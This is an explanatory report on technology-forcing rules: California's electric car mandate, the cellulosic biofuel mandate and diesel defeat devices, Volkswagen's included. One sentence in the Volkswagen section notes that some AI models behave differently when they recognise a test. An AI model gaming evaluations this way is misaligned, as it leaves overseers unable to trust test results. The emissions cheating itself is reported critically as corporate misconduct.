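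Petrol cars improved so much that they undermined one of the original arguments for the mandate. In 1990 many people in government and industry believed that petrol engines could not become dramatically cleaner. Both carmakers and the Board's staff doubted that companies could easily meet the programme's limit for "ultra-low emission" vehicles. Honda met it with a petrol-engined Accord in the 1998 model year, and two years later an Accord met an even stricter limit. The Board had misjudged both technologies, expecting more progress in batteries and less in engines than actually occurred. Carmakers had argued in 1990 that they could use the money better on other clean technologies, and on air quality alone they had a point. But most of them had also argued that tighter limits on petrol cars were infeasible, so the Board could not easily have taken their advice on trust.

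Competition may have limited the industry's resistance. Before proposing a rule, the Board's staff liked to have at least one large carmaker that did not call it infeasible, and in 1990 Ford agreed not to oppose the mandate openly if the Board allowed enough time. Collantes's 2006 doctoral dissertation, *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, uses a mathematical model of rival carmakers deciding how far to comply with a standard. In the model, competition tends to prevent them from colluding, which helps the regulator set better standards. But rivals can still cooperate in court when they all dislike a rule, as the joint lawsuit of 2002 shows.

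### How much of the electric car market California can claim

Critics see the mandate as overreach. The Board set a date based on one prototype and an optimistic speech, and abandoned the first two stages of its schedule before they took effect. Defenders see it as an early investment that produced experience with electric cars and later a market for them. Both descriptions fit the facts up to 2003, so the disagreement is about what caused the growth after that.

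The electric cars of the 1990s contributed less to it than one might expect. Hardly any large carmaker sold battery cars in the years just after 2003. When companies tried again around 2010, they used lithium-ion batteries, which store several times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid ones. The electronics industry had developed these for cameras, laptops and phones. Drachand was right that electronics would lead to better batteries, but wrong by about a decade about when they would be good enough for cars. No carmaker could have met a 10 percent requirement in 2003 at a reasonable price, however hard the Board had pressed.

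One direct link between the Impact and the later electric car market is Alan Cocconi, who designed the Impact's electronics and went on to build an electric sports car that inspired Tesla's first model. But GM developed the Impact before California required any zero-emission vehicles, so this link supports voluntary research at least as much as it supports the mandate.

The mandate's credit system moved money from carmakers that were slow to build electric cars to Tesla, which built nothing else, at a time when the money mattered. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million. It would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million in revenue it got from selling zero-emission credits to other carmakers. Tesla might have survived anyway by raising more capital, and it later earned credits under federal and foreign programmes too. It still dominates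 the American market, with 54 percent of electric car sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cox Automotive estimates reported in AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026).

California also had influence through other governments. Federal law allows states to copy its vehicle standards, and Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* counts 19 that have done so, including the District of Columbia. In 2022, the states using California's emission standards accounted for 40 percent of national new car sales. China later introduced its own credit system, modeled partly on California's, with the first requirement set for 2019. But China also gave its carmakers and battery makers large subsidies, and most of its industry's growth probably owes more to these and to its manufacturing base than to an idea borrowed from California.

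Subsidies make the mandate's effect harder to judge in the United States as well. Over the years, California buyers could receive state rebates, point-of-sale discounts and a federal tax credit of up to $7,500. The state and others also paid for chargers. When the federal credit ended in September 2025, national sales fell sharply. In the third quarter of 2026 they were still 39.5 percent lower than a year before, although buyers rushing to claim the credit had made the earlier figure unusually high. Demand evidently depended on price as well as on what carmakers offered.

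California can therefore claim little credit for the progress in batteries, on which everything else depended. It did create a market for electric cars in the 2010s, when they were still expensive, and it made companies that would rather have waited offer some. It is impossible to measure how much later those companies would otherwise have started, because the mandate, the subsidies and the fall in battery prices all took effect in the same years.

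### The federal waiver and the resolution of 2025

The mandate also depends on federal permission. The Clean Air Act prohibits states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but requires the EPA to waive the prohibition for California unless it finds one of the Act's three grounds for refusal. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* reports more than 50 waivers since the 1960s. The first Trump administration revoked the waiver for the electric car requirement in 2019, and the EPA restored it in 2022. In 2024 the agency granted another waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II.

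In February 2025 the EPA relabelled that waiver and two other recent ones, both for trucks, as "rules". The Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal a federal agency's rules by a fast procedure that the Senate minority cannot filibuster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that waivers were not rules under the Act. Congress repealed all three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

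California and ten other states sued the same day (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). They argue that the EPA had no authority to reclassify its past decisions. The federal government wanted the suit dismissed. At a hearing on 19 February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that the states' argument was legally untested and that there had been "some irregularity" in the procedure (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The 2035 phase-out was still blocked in autumn 2026.

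The states have done better in a second case. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, dating from as far back as 2009, for possible repeal by the same method. Carmakers already meet these rules, but Reichmuth (2026), in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)*, explains that California could fall back on them if it lost the new ones. He writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that supports the standards. On 2 September 2026 a federal court in Washington ordered the EPA to restore the four waivers while the case continues. In October California asked the court to strike down the EPA's actions permanently. The government has appealed against the September order. Goldberg (2026), in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*, reports that it argues the lower court intruded on the authority of Congress.

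The September ruling preserves the older standards but does not revive the schedule for 2026 to 2035. The Board has responded by making compliance with Advanced Clean Cars II optional and starting an emergency rulemaking. Its older rules may stop carmakers from selling dirtier cars than they do now, but don't require further improvement. The state government has meanwhile turned to subsidies. Its new programme gives first-time buyers of zero-emission cars up to $3,500 towards a new car or $1,750 towards a used one. The programme has about $271 million from the state and carmakers.

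### Sales after the mandate was blocked

Zero-emission vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up 19.1 percent of new car sales in the state in the third quarter of 2026, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3 as 12,000 Drivers Benefit* (2026). Fully electric cars made up 16.3 percent, compared with 6.4 percent nationally. The state's share had been 25 percent for most of 2023, two years before Congress acted, so the decline cannot all be due to the loss of the waiver. Ordinary hybrids have grown instead, to a record 22.8 percent of California registrations in the first nine months of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *California Hybrid Market Share Hits Record as EV Registrations Decline* (2026).

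The blocked schedule called for 35 percent of 2026 models. The comparison with 19.1 percent is rough, because a model year differs from a calendar year and companies could have used credits to cover part of the gap. But it suggests that many carmakers would have struggled to meet the first target, and the Board might well have faced demands for another revision. California is still well ahead of the rest of the country, but its lead does not measure the mandate's effect, because petrol in the state costs more than $6 a gallon, there are over 216,000 public chargers, and the national figure includes other states that had adopted California's rules.

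Ford then dropped several electric models in favour of hybrids, Honda cancelled a new electric range, and Volkswagen stopped making its ID.4 electric car in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is trying to terminate EVs in California. Is that even possible?* (2026). Gil Tal, who directs the Electric Vehicle Research Center at the University of California, Davis, says that companies slowed production after they lost the incentives and the government loosened emission standards. He says in KPBS's *High gas prices could push Californians toward EVs* (2026) that when petrol is expensive, "people are looking for EVs, but there is not enough supply." On his account, the rules had been making companies supply more electric cars than they would have chosen to.

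Carmakers reply that customers were not buying enough electric cars even before the rollback. It is hard to tell who is right, because the end of the tax credit reduced demand only three months after Congress blocked the mandate. Some investment has survived. GM's president, Mark Reuss, said in 2026 that the company might be "a little slower" on electric cars but was "in for the long haul", because it had already paid for the designs and expected the rest of the world to switch to electric cars.

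## Cellulosic biofuel: a mandate the technology did not meet

California's electric car mandate depended on batteries that another industry was developing, but carmakers could at least design and build the cars. The Energy Independence and Security Act, which Congress passed in December 2007, required oil refiners and fuel importers to use growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, and they relied almost completely on other companies to learn how to make it in quantity. The law called for 100 million gallons in 2010 and 16 billion in 2022. In 2022 producers supplied about 4 percent of that amount, mostly as gas from decaying waste.

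### Why stalks are harder to turn into fuel than maize

Cellulosic biofuel is made from the tough structural parts of plants, such as straw, maize stalks, switchgrass and wood. It must also produce at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas over its life cycle than the petrol or diesel it replaces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026).

Ordinary American ethanol comes from the starch in maize kernels. Starch and cellulose are both long chains of glucose, a sugar, and on paper they turn into ethanol in the same two steps:

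(C₆H₁₀O₅)ₙ + n H₂O → n C₆H₁₂O₆

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

To make ethanol, producers use enzymes to split starch or cellulose into sugar, which yeast then ferments. Cheap enzymes quickly cut the loosely coiled chains of starch, which plants store as food. Cellulose supports the plant, and its straight chains pack into crystalline fibres that enzymes can barely enter. Hemicellulose and lignin surround these fibres. A producer therefore has to break the structure open with heat, steam or acid, which also creates substances that slow the yeast, and then use larger doses of more expensive enzymes. Part of the hemicellulose turns into sugars that ordinary brewer's yeast cannot ferment, and lignin yields no sugar.

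Researchers could do all this in a laboratory by 2007, but a factory has to do it continuously, with bales of stalks that vary in moisture, rot in storage and carry grit that wears out machinery. Making 16 billion gallons of ethanol a year would also take 200 million tons of plant matter, at about 80 gallons per dry ton.

### What Congress required and what producers made

A 2005 law had required 250 million gallons a year from 2013. When Congress set much higher targets in 2007, nobody was producing the fuel on a commercial scale. The table shows the targets, the volumes the EPA substituted for them and the volumes produced, in millions of gallons adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

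| Year | 2007 Act | EPA requirement | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0, later rescinded | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, struck down | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 252 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 413 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
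| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 568 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |
| 2023 | None | 840 | 774 |
| 2024 | None | 1,010, cut from 1,090 | 1,013 |
| 2025 | None | 1,210, cut from 1,380 | About 1,210 available |

The requirements come from the Congressional Research Service and EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards*. Production figures for 2013 to 2024 come from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, which counts the compliance credits producers generated. The 2012 figure, about 22,000 gallons, comes from a legal blog post, *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013).

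From 2010 to 2022 the Act called for a total of about 72 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel, and producers made about 3 billion. They came close to the EPA's yearly requirements in most years because the agency based those requirements on how much it expected them to make. It set the 2014 requirement in November 2015, when it already knew how much they had made in 2014.

The jump in 2014 happened because the EPA began that July to accept biogas as a cellulosic fuel. Biogas is mostly methane, which bacteria give off as they digest paper, food and other waste in landfills, and landfill operators had been capturing it for decades. It can power lorries and buses built for natural gas once it has been cleaned and compressed or chilled. Krueger (2015) reports that producers generated about 33 million cellulosic credits in 2014, of which ethanol accounted for fewer than 700,000. The mandate thus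 helped move a known fuel into vehicles, while ethanol from stalks and grass remained negligible.

### How refiners complied without the fuel

The law requires companies to use renewable fuel but does not explicitly require anyone to produce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015). Each year the EPA converts the required national volume into a percentage, which every refiner and importer multiplies by its own petrol and diesel sales to find how many credits it must submit. Producers attach a credit to each gallon they make. Once someone blends or uses the fuel, the credit separates from it, and companies can trade the credit or save it for one more year. A refiner that falls short may carry the deficit forward for a year, but must then cover it as well as meet that year's requirement.

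Congress knew the fuel might not arrive, and it gave the EPA less choice about postponement than the agency had under the car limits. If the EPA projects that cellulosic production will be below the statutory volume, it must reduce the requirement to the projected volume. It must then also sell waiver credits, which refiners can buy in place of fuel. The law sets the price per gallon, with both dollar amounts adjusted for inflation:

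waiver credit = the greater of $0.25 and ($3.00 − wholesale price of petrol)

In 2012, a refiner with 5 percent of the market needed 522,500 cellulosic biofuel credits, while all producers together made about 22,000 gallons of the fuel. With petrol at $2.20 a gallon, a waiver credit would cost $0.80 before the inflation adjustment, and the whole industry would pay about $8 million. This was a small sum for oil companies, but refiners complained in court of having to pay for "phantom gallons" of fuel that did not exist.

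### *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, challenged the 2012 requirement. The EPA had projected 8.65 million gallons, or 10.45 million after adjusting for energy content. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, had estimated 6.9 million, and the law required the EPA to base its figure on that estimate. Both agencies had looked at the same factories, but the EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied on the start-up dates that the owners gave.

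The EPA also explained that it was trying to promote growth in the industry as well as forecast production. It wrote that the requirement "helps drive the production of volumes that will be made available", and it wanted to balance that goal against uncertainty. It worried that a low figure would depress the market.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the cellulosic requirement on 25 January 2013. Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that the EPA had let "the wish be father to the thought". He accepted that the agency could depart from the statisticians' estimate and could hardly avoid asking producers about their plans. But he held that it could not deliberately prefer the risk of overestimating, mainly because "projected volume" means a prediction of what will actually happen.

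He also relied on the waiver's purpose. Congress had made the reduction compulsory so that refiners would not be fined for failing to buy fuel that did not exist, and an inflated forecast would defeat that protection. Carrying a deficit forward would not help much either, because by the court's figures production was zero in both 2010 and 2011, when the EPA had projected 5 million and 6.6 million gallons.

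The EPA's best precedents were earlier rulings in which the same court had let it base standards on unfinished technology that engineers had a plausible plan to complete. Williams distinguished those cases because the regulated industry had the skill to solve the problem. He summed up the biofuel arrangement as, "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were the refiners, while the producers had the expertise and the factories and stood to make the profit.

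The court was interpreting one waiver clause, so its ruling did not forbid Congress to force technology through customers. In the same opinion, it upheld the EPA's refusal to lower the wider target for advanced biofuels, the class that includes cellulosic fuel. The EPA had said that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the 490-million-gallon gap. Williams agreed that this was plausible because companies already knew how to make both. The main constraint on production was the lack of a market, which continued pressure would tend to solve.

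He probably overstated the case when he wrote that refiners could not even "contribute to" the growth of cellulosic fuel. Oil companies have chemical engineers and capital, and BP and Shell had both invested in cellulosic ethanol before dropping large projects in 2012. Carmakers had also relied on outside suppliers, but under the 1970 Act they could not sell a car that failed the emissions standard. Refiners had much less at stake. Their obligation shrank almost to nothing if nobody made the fuel, and any fuel that was made competed with their own product, yet they had to buy it.

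### The programme in 2026

The Act specifies no volumes after 2022 and requires the EPA to set them. The EPA must set the cellulosic volume on the assumption that no waiver will be necessary, so since 2023 the cellulosic mandate has been a feasibility-based standard by law. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) requires 1.36 billion gallons in 2026 and 1.43 billion in 2027. Even these modest volumes are hard to forecast. The agency had to cut the 2024 and 2025 requirements after setting them, and it has changed its method to avoid doing so again.

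Most of the fuel is still biogas. The limit is now the number of vehicles that can burn it, and in California biogas already supplies about 97 percent of the natural gas used in transport. Biogas groups dispute the EPA's estimate, arguing that the targets are below what they could produce and may hold back growth, according to *EPA Finalizes Record-High 2026–2027 Renewable Fuel Standard Volume Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The refiners' trade association, AFPM, also objects to the rule and has asked the D.C. Circuit to review it (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

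The EPA also counts ethanol made from the fibre in maize kernels, which existing ethanol plants can produce with little new equipment. It assumes that 90 percent of plants will do so and that about 1 percent of their output will qualify. The United States made 16.5 billion gallons of ethanol in 2025, so this would be about 150 million gallons. The agency projects no output from other cellulosic fuels, because no producer has yet sustained production of them in the country.

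### Why the fuel did not arrive

The Congressional Research Service lists, but does not rank, many reasons why the wider renewable fuel programme missed its targets, including slow technical progress, limited federal help, oil prices and the time the EPA took to approve new fuels.

The financial crisis explains part of the early shortfall. A factory due to open in 2010 needed money in 2008, when lenders were turning down even proven projects. But the crisis had passed by the time three large plants opened in 2014 and 2015, one built by Abengoa in Kansas and two in Iowa by DuPont and a joint venture called POET-DSM. The companies designed each plant to make 20 to 30 million gallons a year, so the country would have needed more than 500 like them to reach 16 billion. Abengoa's American biofuel business was bankrupt by 2016. DuPont gave up its plant in 2017, and the company that bought it converted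 it to make biogas. POET-DSM stopped commercial production a few years later.

Oil prices fell too late to explain the first failures. Crude cost around $100 a barrel from 2011 to the middle of 2014, and producers still made almost no cellulosic fuel. The price then halved just as the three plants were starting up, which must have hurt them. The waiver credit partly offset this, because its price rises when petrol gets cheaper, and so does the amount a refiner will pay for cellulosic fuel to avoid buying a credit. Biogas production grew despite cheap natural gas, because the credits and California's own fuel subsidies made up the difference.

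The waiver's effect on investment is harder to assess. Anyone financing a factory needs to expect ten or twenty years of sales, but the EPA set the requirement one year at a time, sometimes after the year had ended. Waiver credits also limited what refiners would pay for the fuel. An undated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* raises the possibility that resetting the volumes would add to uncertainty for industry and financiers, and the EPA now writes that retroactive waivers could discourage investment. Neither estimates how much investment the country lost. The waiver still left a market for fuel from working plants, because the EPA included their expected output in the requirement and refiners had to buy that fuel or pay for credits instead.

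The most convincing explanation for the ethanol shortfall is cost and chemistry at factory scale. Biogas and cellulosic ethanol earned the same kind of credit under the same waiver. Total cellulosic credits grew about thirtyfold between 2014 and 2024, mostly from biogas, which companies already knew how to make, while ethanol from stalks and grass hardly grew. The comparison is imperfect because biogas projects are usually smaller and quicker to build, which makes them less exposed to changes in policy. A mandate without a waiver might have made refiners pay more for each gallon and kept some of the ethanol plants open longer, but it would also have fined refiners for falling short by billions of gallons that nobody yet knew how to make at a reasonable price.

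## Diesel emission limits: standards met in the test and not on the road

The biofuel shortfall was public, because the EPA counted the gallons. Diesel manufacturers, by contrast, seemed for years to be meeting their limits. Their engines passed the official test but emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. In the two largest American cases, the government charged that manufacturers had programmed their engines to do this.

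American law calls such software a defeat device. The term covers any feature, disclosed or not, that weakens the emission controls in conditions a driver can expect to meet. There are exceptions, for example if the official test substantially includes those conditions, or if the engine needs the feature to start or to avoid damage.

### Why nitrogen oxides are hard to control in a diesel

Air is mostly nitrogen, and in the heat of an engine cylinder some of it combines with oxygen:

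N₂ + O₂ → 2 NO

A three-way catalyst cannot break down the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, because a diesel engine burns its fuel with more air than it needs and so leaves too much oxygen in the exhaust. Engineers can reduce nitrogen oxides by making the fuel burn at a lower temperature, but this tends to increase soot and fuel consumption.

Manufacturers have three main methods. Exhaust gas recirculation sends part of the exhaust back into the cylinder to cool the combustion. A lean NOx trap stores nitrogen oxides on a catalyst, and every so often the engine burns extra fuel for a short time to convert them to nitrogen. Selective catalytic reduction injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which turns into ammonia in the hot exhaust and reacts with the nitrogen oxides:

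4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The estimates in the table come from *NOx control technologies for Euro 6 diesel passenger cars* (Yang, Franco and colleagues, 2015). The first cost is for engines below 2 litres and the second is for larger ones.

| Method | Cost per car | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | $142 or $160 | Worsens fuel economy and works poorly at high engine load |
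| Lean NOx trap | $320 or $509 | Fast or uphill driving can overwhelm it; larger engines use about 2 percent more fuel |
| Urea system | $418 or $494 | Needs a tank, refills and exhaust of at least 180°C, which city driving may not provide |

Diesels need other equipment too, mainly to control soot. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that bringing a 1.5-litre diesel engine from no controls to the European Euro 6 standard cost about $1,400, compared with $360 for a petrol engine of the same size.

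Some of these costs continue after the sale. A manufacturer that turns the controls down on the road can offer better fuel economy or fewer refills, and the driver will not notice the extra pollution. Some owners pay to disable the controls. Schaeffer (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives that many businesses advertise products to "delete" them. According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, which cited an EPA memorandum, nearly 14 percent of the state's diesel pickups may have had such products installed.

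### The truck engine settlement of 1998

In October 1998 seven companies, which made 95 percent of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States, settled charges that they had put defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) says the engines met the limit during the EPA's 20-minute test but on the highway emitted up to three times the nitrogen oxides it allowed. The test imitated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. At highway speeds, the engine's computer switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides. The government estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or 6 percent of that year's nitrogen oxide emissions from cars, trucks and industry.

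The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine. The EPA expected them to spend more than $850 million on cleaner new engines, work on old ones and extra testing. The companies also promised to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002, 15 months early.

The engine makers denied breaking the law and said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. They claimed to have warned the agency as early as 1994 that its test did not represent real driving and that they could pass it by adjusting the electronic controls. The EPA said it had learned only in 1997 how widespread the problem was. In 2000 the House Commerce Committee called the agency "grossly negligent" for failing to fix the test, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA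 Over Truck Emissions* (2000). If the companies did give that warning, the EPA was slow to act on it, and the companies knew that passing the test proved little about their engines' emissions on the highway.

The government held them to the earlier date, though it had treated Chrysler more leniently in 1973. In July 2002 the Speaker of the House and other lawmakers pressed for a delay on behalf of Caterpillar, which could not meet the deadline and faced stiff penalties (Work Truck, 2002). Christine Todd Whitman, who then headed the EPA, defended the deadline in a letter quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, and the White House reportedly supported her.

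### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a new diesel engine for the American market. The federal limit was an average of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile across a company's new cars, less than a fifth of the limit in the 1970 Act. European diesels could still meet European limits without a trap or a urea system, according to *Concept Study for NOx Aftertreatment Systems for Europe*. The American limit therefore required equipment that most of Volkswagen's diesels had never needed.

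In a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the limit and attract enough American buyers. Engineers working for them borrowed an idea from its subsidiary Audi and wrote software to detect the official test. According to the statement, some engineers objected. In November 2006 a supervisor in charge of engine development heard their concerns and told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

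Regulators test a car on rollers in a laboratory, where it follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for that sequence, ran the emission controls fully when it found a match, and turned them down otherwise. Some AI models similarly behave differently when they recognise a test.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on ordinary roads and that this was overstressing the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the steering, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through an update in 2014, and told regulators and customers that it would improve the cars.

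Audi cheated with its larger 3-litre engines by having them inject less AdBlue on the road than in the test. Using enough of it would have required a bigger tank and therefore a smaller boot. Audi also wanted cars to go further between services. In all, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

### The road tests that exposed it

With the tests that exposed Volkswagen, the ICCT was trying to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that did the work. European researchers had found diesel cars exceeding their limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT wanted to test cars sold there. The award for the work was about $69,000, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report.

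Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable instruments to measure the exhaust from three cars while driving on highways, in city traffic and up a mountain road in California. They also tested two of the cars in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. Their report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two highest emitters as Volkswagens.

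| Car | Equipment | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | Urea system | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| Third car | Urea system | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

None of the cars had shown a fault code beforehand. The second Volkswagen also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few to draw conclusions about diesels in general. Their measurements also could not by themselves prove why the Volkswagens' emissions were so much lower in the laboratory.

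For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations. The regulators kept testing the cars themselves, asked more specific questions and threatened to refuse certificates for 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. The company formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September. In the weeks around the admission, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

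Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total of $20 billion comes to about $34,000 per car, compared with about $800 per engine in the truck settlement, even including the money spent on cleaner engines.

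### How testing changed

American regulators had already extended truck testing beyond the original laboratory cycle. *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method* (Music, 2011) reports that by 2011 new truck engines were subject to two laboratory tests as well as tests in use. Manufacturers carry out some of the road tests and send the data to the EPA. There was no equivalent on-road testing requirement for cars when Thompson and colleagues did their study.

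A week after announcing the Volkswagen violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) records. Volkswagen's settlement also required the company to test its cars on the road with the type of portable instrument that had revealed the violation.

The European Union had been considering two remedies before the scandal: laboratory tests with randomly generated driving sequences, and tests on the road. It chose road tests, which became part of new-car approval from 2017.

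Yang and colleagues' results show why Europe needed a better test. They analysed laboratory measurements of 32 Euro 6 diesels by the German motoring club ADAC. All but one met the NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the official test. In a somewhat more realistic laboratory test, cars with lean NOx traps emitted on average eight times as much NOx as in the official test, and cars with urea systems 2.8 times as much. One car emitted 15 times the limit. A few manufacturers' cars performed acceptably in both tests. The results do not show that the other manufacturers used illegal software, since a company can tune an engine closely to the official test without programming it to recognise when it is being tested.

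The new European test is harder to prepare for, but it still leaves out some driving. *Impact of Demanding Low Temperature Urban Operation* (2018) notes that official road tests need not include the slowest traffic or the coldest weather, when exhaust treatment has most difficulty, and it therefore tested three recent diesels in those conditions. Selleri and Melas report that diesel and petrol cars now emit more ammonia and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. A road test that measures only nitrogen oxides would not detect either increase. Some recent diesels emit more than 12 milligrams of nitrous oxide per kilometre.

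The evidence on American trucks is encouraging but incomplete. Cooke (2026), of the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, credits the rules that followed the 1998 scandal with large reductions in soot and nitrogen oxides. His paper, *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, also warns that proposals from the EPA and Congress would weaken the next limits and their enforcement on the road. The California Energy Commission's *In-Use Emissions Testing and Activity Profiles for On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, which covers a 200-vehicle test programme, says that trucks in service can still emit more than their designers intended.

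### Whether strict limits or weak tests were to blame

The American limit gave Volkswagen a motive to cheat, as the company's own statement of facts shows. The same engine might have passed a looser limit honestly. But Europe's limit was roughly twice as high, and many diesels there still polluted far more in realistic driving than in the official test. Emission controls cost money and use fuel at any limit, so a company gains by turning them down whenever nobody is measuring emissions.

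Weak testing therefore explains more of the problem. The truck test left out the highway driving in which the engines saved fuel, and Volkswagen knew in advance exactly how regulators would drive its cars. Just Auto's *Cars emit more NOx than trucks and buses* describes an ICCT comparison in which modern diesel cars in Europe emitted more than twice as much nitrogen oxide as modern trucks and buses. The ICCT attributed this largely to differences in how governments regulated the two. Trucks also have more room for equipment and cost more, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

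Known technology could come close to meeting the American limit in ordinary driving. The third car in the West Virginia study mostly met it on the road, using the same kind of urea system as the second Volkswagen. But that car was larger, with a 3-litre engine, and was probably easier to sell at a price that covered the equipment. The study therefore doesn't show that Volkswagen could have come close to the limit in a small car at a price Americans would pay.

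Volkswagen did not have to sell diesels in the United States. Petrol cars could meet the same limit more cheaply, and diesels made up less than 1 percent of American passenger vehicle sales in 2014. The company could also have charged more for its diesels, accepted a smaller boot and more frequent refills, or waited until it had a better engine. Instead, its supervisors gambled that nobody would measure the cars' emissions on the road, and nobody did for about five years.

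## Do these cases refute the claim that enacted rules cap effort?

The cases refute the claim that enacted rules always freeze existing practice, because the 1970 car limits and the sulphur dioxide rules led companies to install equipment that few or none of them had used before. They largely support the claim that companies do only what a rule requires, since companies often stopped at the required level. It is unclear whether the mere prospect of a rule would have made companies work harder, partly because an enacted standard with a distant deadline can leave a company almost as uncertain as a bill would.

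### Invention under strict rules: the evidence from car patents

A rule that only recorded what companies already did would give them no reason to invent anything. Lee and colleagues counted patents to find out whether the American car rules prompted invention. They searched patent records by keyword and official class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,108 emission-control patents that companies applied for between 1968 and 1998 and later obtained. A similar search found 6,357 patents on car safety.

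To measure how strict the rules were, they used estimates of what the required equipment cost. By the EPA's figures, cutting emissions by 90 percent added about $746 to the cost of a car, and the limits that took effect in 1994 added about $97 more. Their model was roughly:

expected patents = exp(a + b × log(equipment cost) + c × all car patents + year effect)

The equipment cost is from one or two years earlier. The count of all car patents keeps a general boom in car invention from looking like a response to emission rules, and the year effect accounts for anything else that made a particular year unusual. If stricter rules prompted more invention, b should be positive.

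For emission patents, b could not be distinguished from zero. For safety patents it was positive overall, but within that group it was positive for airbags and not for seat belts. This fits the idea of technology forcing, because carmakers already had seat belts when the government began to require passive restraints.

Lee and colleagues argue that the emission result is misleading because b is an average over the whole period, and limits did not tighten for about 30 percent of that time, mainly in the 1980s. They rely on the year effects, which were positive in the 1970s and 1990s, when carmakers were preparing for strict new limits. But a year effect cannot separate the effect of a new law from that of an oil crisis or anything else that happened at the same time.

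In a companion paper on 2,098 emission patents from 1970 to 1998, Lee and colleagues estimated the link with cost separately for seven periods.

| Patent applications | Emission rules at the time | Link between equipment cost and patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 1970 Act passed, limits due in 1975 and 1976 | Positive |
| 1974–1977 | Interim limits in force, full limits postponed | None found |
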